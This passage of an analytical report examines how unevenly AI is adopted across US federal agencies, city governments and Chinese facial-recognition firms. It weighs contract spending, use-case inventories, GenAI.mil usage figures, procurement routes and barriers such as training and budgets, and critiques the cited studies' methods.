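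At the Pentagon, a disagreement over two contract restrictions was enough to remove a model that the department had chosen and was already using. A lower price would not have settled it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal, which gave the department another supplier, but staff who had built their work around Claude still had to rebuild it. A civilian agency that chooses Claude at a 40% discount now has to budget for the same rebuilding, at least until the courts decide how far an order like February's can reach.

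## How unevenly AI has spread across public bodies and regulated industries

The $1 offers made an AI assistant affordable for every federal agency, but the Department of Defense accounts for almost all the money in federal AI contracts. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 such contracts, of which the department held 1,319. Its contracts made up $90.7bn, or 98.9%, of the total potential value, which is the most agencies could spend if they used every option in their contracts. All other agencies shared about $1bn. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) list $197m at the Department of Commerce, $138m at Health and Human Services, $45m at NASA and $890,000 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contract, five more than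 in 2024.

By 2026 agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2bn, only 8% of the contracts' potential value but more than ten times the 2024 figure of $675m. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts AI obligations at $5.6bn over those three years, or about $1.9bn a year, with growth of only 6% over the period. The estimates probably differ because they count different contracts as AI. The concentration in defence is more certain than the growth rate, because the Pentagon also holds three-quarters of the contracts by number.

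Contract value is also a poor guide to adoption. An assistant that an agency buys for $1 adds only $1 to the total, and an AI feature that a supplier includes in office software adds nothing. Civilian agencies may therefore use far more AI than their 1% share suggests. Most of the potential value is in contracts that pay the supplier's costs or depend on later orders, although firm fixed prices are becoming more common. Dawson and colleagues interpret the growth in fixed prices as a sign that agencies now know better what to ask for. The fixed-price order of April 2026 also encourages such contracts, so later growth will be weaker evidence that agencies have improved.

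### What agencies list and what staff use

Most federal agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses. The lists for 2025 contain 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Health and Human Services has the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367. The Pentagon, which has nearly all the contract value, has no list because it and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

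Reports of the growth since 2024 range from 69% to 105%. The higher figure is based on an early count of 1,757 uses for 2024, but FedScoop reported that the 2024 lists eventually reached 2,133, which gives 69%. Some of the increase may come from clearer reporting instructions and from agencies that listed uses for the first time. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) avoids the effect of first-time reporting by following 11 agencies, whose combined total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

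A listed use may involve very little work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. The entries also differ greatly in size, though each counts as one use. The US International Trade Commission, a small agency, lists only ready-made Microsoft products in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), such as an email-sorting tool with between 1 and 100 users, while Veterans Affairs lists a voice system for its call centres.

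Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 AI uses each, against five at agencies with fewer than 1,000, and Brookings concludes from this that large agencies are pulling ahead. These averages alone do not prove that small agencies lag, because they do not account for size. The 11 small agencies that reported had 60 uses among at most 11,000 employees, or at least five per 1,000, while Veterans Affairs, with more than 400,000 employees, has fewer than one per 1,000. Neither ratio measures how much work the tools do.

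The best usage figures come from the Pentagon, which launched a generative AI service called GenAI.mil in December 2025. It gives military and civilian staff access to commercial assistants, though at first it offered only Google's Gemini.

| Date | Number | What officials or reporters said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department |
| June 2026 | 1.5m | Staff using GenAI.mil |
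| Late August 2026 | 1.7m | Users, in a workforce of 3m |
| September 2026 | More than 2m | Users in one week |
| September 2026 | About 0.5m | "Power users" |

The first two figures come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the same 1.5 million as daily users, which would mean far heavier use. The August figure comes from Fortune (2026). The weekly figure, from Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), is the most informative because it states a period, but it counts a sergeant who asked one question the same as an analyst who used the tool all week. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) reported a number closer to regular use, though "power user" has no standard definition.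 On these figures, about two-thirds of the workforce opened the service in a week and perhaps a sixth relied on it.

State and city governments do not report to the federal lists, so the evidence on them comes mainly from contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah alone, but a contract does not show whether staff use the system. Figures from other countries are incomplete and quickly go out of date. In Britain, 37% of the 87 government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in 2023 had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes.

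### Are private firms ahead?

Breeden (2026), in *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies*, contrasts workers who already use AI in their everyday jobs, according to Census data, with government leaders who are still testing ways to do the same. The contrast is plausible, but the usual numbers cannot settle it. In the autumn of 2025, about one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. If 28 of 441 federal agencies have an AI contract, the government's share is 6%, which looks worse, but that figure counts contracts rather than use.

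The two percentages measure different things. Most American firms have fewer than 20 employees, so a survey that gives each firm equal weight mostly reflects small businesses. The federal figure misses every agency that uses a free assistant or AI inside existing software. The Pentagon's weekly figure counts people, and by that measure its staff probably use AI more than staff at most private firms. A fair comparison would require asking workers doing similar jobs in both sectors how often they use AI and for which tasks.

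Regulated industries are no easier to compare, since insurance claims miss much of the medical AI that hospitals run.

### How AI reaches city offices

Official counts also miss AI that nobody formally bought. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities already used AI, and five could not build their own. The formal route is a competition between suppliers, but the employees described several ways round it:

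- Staff can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, or sign up for free ones, because a purchase below a set price needs no competition.
- Companies, universities and foundations donate tools.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without reopening its terms.
- Suppliers add AI to software that the city already uses.

The price limit exists because cities assume that cheap purchases carry little risk. That is true of pencils, but a free AI tool may handle confidential records. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service whose supplier could have trained its models on residents' information. Employees in several cities also struggled to switch off AI features added to software they already used. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

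Purchasing rules in these cities therefore affected which AI tools they adopted as well as how fast, because the rules made cheap chatbots much easier to get than larger systems. Some IT managers learned only later which tools other departments had bought, so a survey of city IT offices would probably undercount the AI tools in use. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that also covered free tools, but it works only if staff report them.

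Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools arrive outside the formal process. Their interviews are good evidence that these informal routes exist and matter, but interviews with 19 people cannot show what share of a city's AI came through each route. The researchers also found the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. Smaller cities have fewer staff to run a competition, so they might rely on the informal routes even more.

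### Police contracts and commercial AI in China

Public purchases can also speed up adoption in the private sector. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial recognition firms, which need huge numbers of face images to train their algorithms. Police forces have those images, and a firm that wins a police contract often gets access to them. It can then reuse the data, or the algorithms trained on them, in products for shops and offices.

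A police contract could also hold a firm back, because engineers who work for the police are not working on commercial products. In a simplified form, the model behind the study is

change in commercial software = direct effect of the data + effect of other tools the firm can reuse − commercial work the contract displaces

The reusable tools include software for storing and moving large amounts of data. In theory, the total may or may not be positive, so Beraja and colleagues had to measure it.

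Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had all won police contracts but received different amounts of data. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police may choose better firms, and a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the police agency's prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more high-resolution surveillance cameras than the median. They used the government's software register to count each firm's new products before and after the contract, and a neural network to sort the products into commercial and government ones.

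Suppose a firm with a data-rich contract releases five more commercial products over the next three years than it otherwise would have, and a firm with a data-scarce contract releases three more. The estimated effect of the extra data is the difference, two products, which is about what the study found. The firms also produced more government software, so they were not simply moving engineers from government to commercial products.

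The main threat to this result is that firms with data-rich contracts might already have been growing faster. Beraja and colleagues found no difference in software output between the two groups before the contracts, and they controlled for each firm's age, capital and earlier output. They also tested whether data-rich contracts brought more capital, different tasks, a better reputation, easier access to local customers or closer ties with local officials, and concluded that none of these explained the result. Controlling for the firms' potential to benefit from data-handling tools barely changed the estimate, which suggests that the data and algorithms themselves explain the result.

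Some doubt remains, because a firm's prospects can change in ways that earlier records don't capture. The number of cameras is a stand-in for the data a firm received, and the number of registered products is a weak measure of sales or quality. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, credited the paper and a companion study as the first to show important commercial benefits from government purchases of AI software. In the companion study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition, so the programme that brought firms commercial gains also helped the state control protest.

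American federal agencies restrict how suppliers may train models on government data. This gives the public more privacy, but suppliers largely lose a benefit that might have drawn some of them to government work.

### Skills, old systems, poor data and public distrust

A lack of training, as well as contracts and budgets, may slow AI adoption. Gomes (2026) blames it in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. Gomes designed a 20-hour course for public employees in Brazil's Federal District on how AI models work and how to write instructions for them, apply them to office documents and protect confidential data. In an office handling disciplinary cases for the health department, the average processing time fell by 18.2% in the year the training began, from 17.9 days to about 14.7. At an internal control unit in the economic development department, it fell by 50% the following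 year.

Gomes acknowledges having devised and taught the method, managed both units and signed the official report on the first. Neither unit had a comparison group. The first unit's baseline is also doubtful because 2023 was an unusual year. In August staff worked overtime on a batch of cases close to their legal deadlines, and in October a decree created a new section within the unit to adjudicate cases. Processing might have sped up in 2024 as that section settled in, even without AI.

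The study also does not show whether training matters more than money, because both offices used free versions of commercial assistants and needed no contract or budget. Training may well be the main obstacle for such an office, but an agency that needs a paid system connected to its records faces other obstacles first.

Brookings found evidence of several obstacles to AI adoption, partly from interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Old computer systems and badly organised data make AI, like any new software, harder to connect. The Paperwork Reduction Act can delay an agency's survey of the public about a tool by six to nine months. Managers are often wary of failure, and technologists whose pilots had grown into working systems credited supervisors who let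 them experiment. The administration has linked AI to job cuts, which may also have made employees reluctant to help. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI, which makes officials cautious about using it on the public.

Budgets are another obstacle. Agencies begin planning a year and a half before the money arrives, and a pilot can become obsolete in that time. However, Congress has renewed the Technology Modernization Fund's power to make awards, which had lapsed for about two months.

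Most agencies face all of these obstacles, so listing them doesn't show which one matters most. Each obstacle should produce a different pattern of AI adoption when conditions change.

| Main obstacle | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Budget | Use rises when a tool is free and falls when charges begin |
| Contract rules | Use rises after a rule changes, even at the same price |
| Skills | Use stays low after staff get a tool and rises where they get training |
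| Old systems and poor data | Stand-alone assistants spread, but tools that need the agency's records stall |
| Public distrust | Internal uses spread, but those that affect the public stall |

GenAI.mil is the most useful test so far. Its users rose from 80,000 to 1.5m in six months, too short a time for the Pentagon to replace its old systems or retrain most of its staff. Staff did get access to a commercial assistant and, according to The Next Web, clearer instructions to use it, so access and permission seem to have been the main obstacles to light use. Regular use spread to far fewer people, possibly because the rest lack training or because the assistant does not help much with their jobs.

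Civilian agencies will provide another test as they move from $1 offers to paying for what they use. A sharp fall in use would suggest that budgets limit adoption, especially if agencies with money to spare kept using the tools. To test the training explanation, a government could give the same tool to 40 offices, train staff at 20 of them chosen at random, and compare use and processing times a year later.

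### Do the gaps matter?

One fear is that regulators and civilian agencies will fall behind the companies they oversee while the armed forces move ahead. Denford and colleagues argue that the current administration's emphasis on fast deployment may widen differences between agencies, because only those with technical staff and good data can act on it. The contract figures fit this concern, but they are weak evidence about regulators. An official who checks a bank's lending software needs to be able to test it, and a large AI budget does not guarantee that they can.

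Officials can struggle to judge the AI systems they buy. A coalition of state and local governments has written a form with 23 questions for AI suppliers, on topics such as training data and accuracy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Officials wanted the forms to help them assess risk, but suppliers often treated them as marketing, and the answers frequently lacked the detail needed to evaluate a system. In the earlier study of cities, a privacy specialist said her department could ask for a measure of accuracy but could not tell whether the answer was good. These officials were buying AI rather than regulating it, but regulators would also need to be able to judge such answers.

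The Pentagon leads in AI adoption, but its use is hard to scrutinize. The department does not have to list its AI uses, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its two million weekly users are drafting job descriptions and how many are doing more dangerous work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried about slow adoption. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Slow spread gives people time to notice and correct failures. The large share of pilots in the federal lists fits their account. GenAI.mil's rapid growth is also consistent with it, because starting to use an assistant is much easier than redesigning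 a job.

Their argument depends on agencies using the extra time to check their systems. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed AI uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information on managing risks. Some agencies may have run the tests without completing the paperwork, but others may not have run them. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human check on AI "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). State contracts can also make problems harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists found that some last a decade or more, and that only 2.4% of the provisions in those it analysed deal with fairness and accountability.

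An audit could show how many of these checks are really missing. Veterans Affairs would be the obvious place to start because it lists 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses of AI, including software that summarises patients' clinical records.
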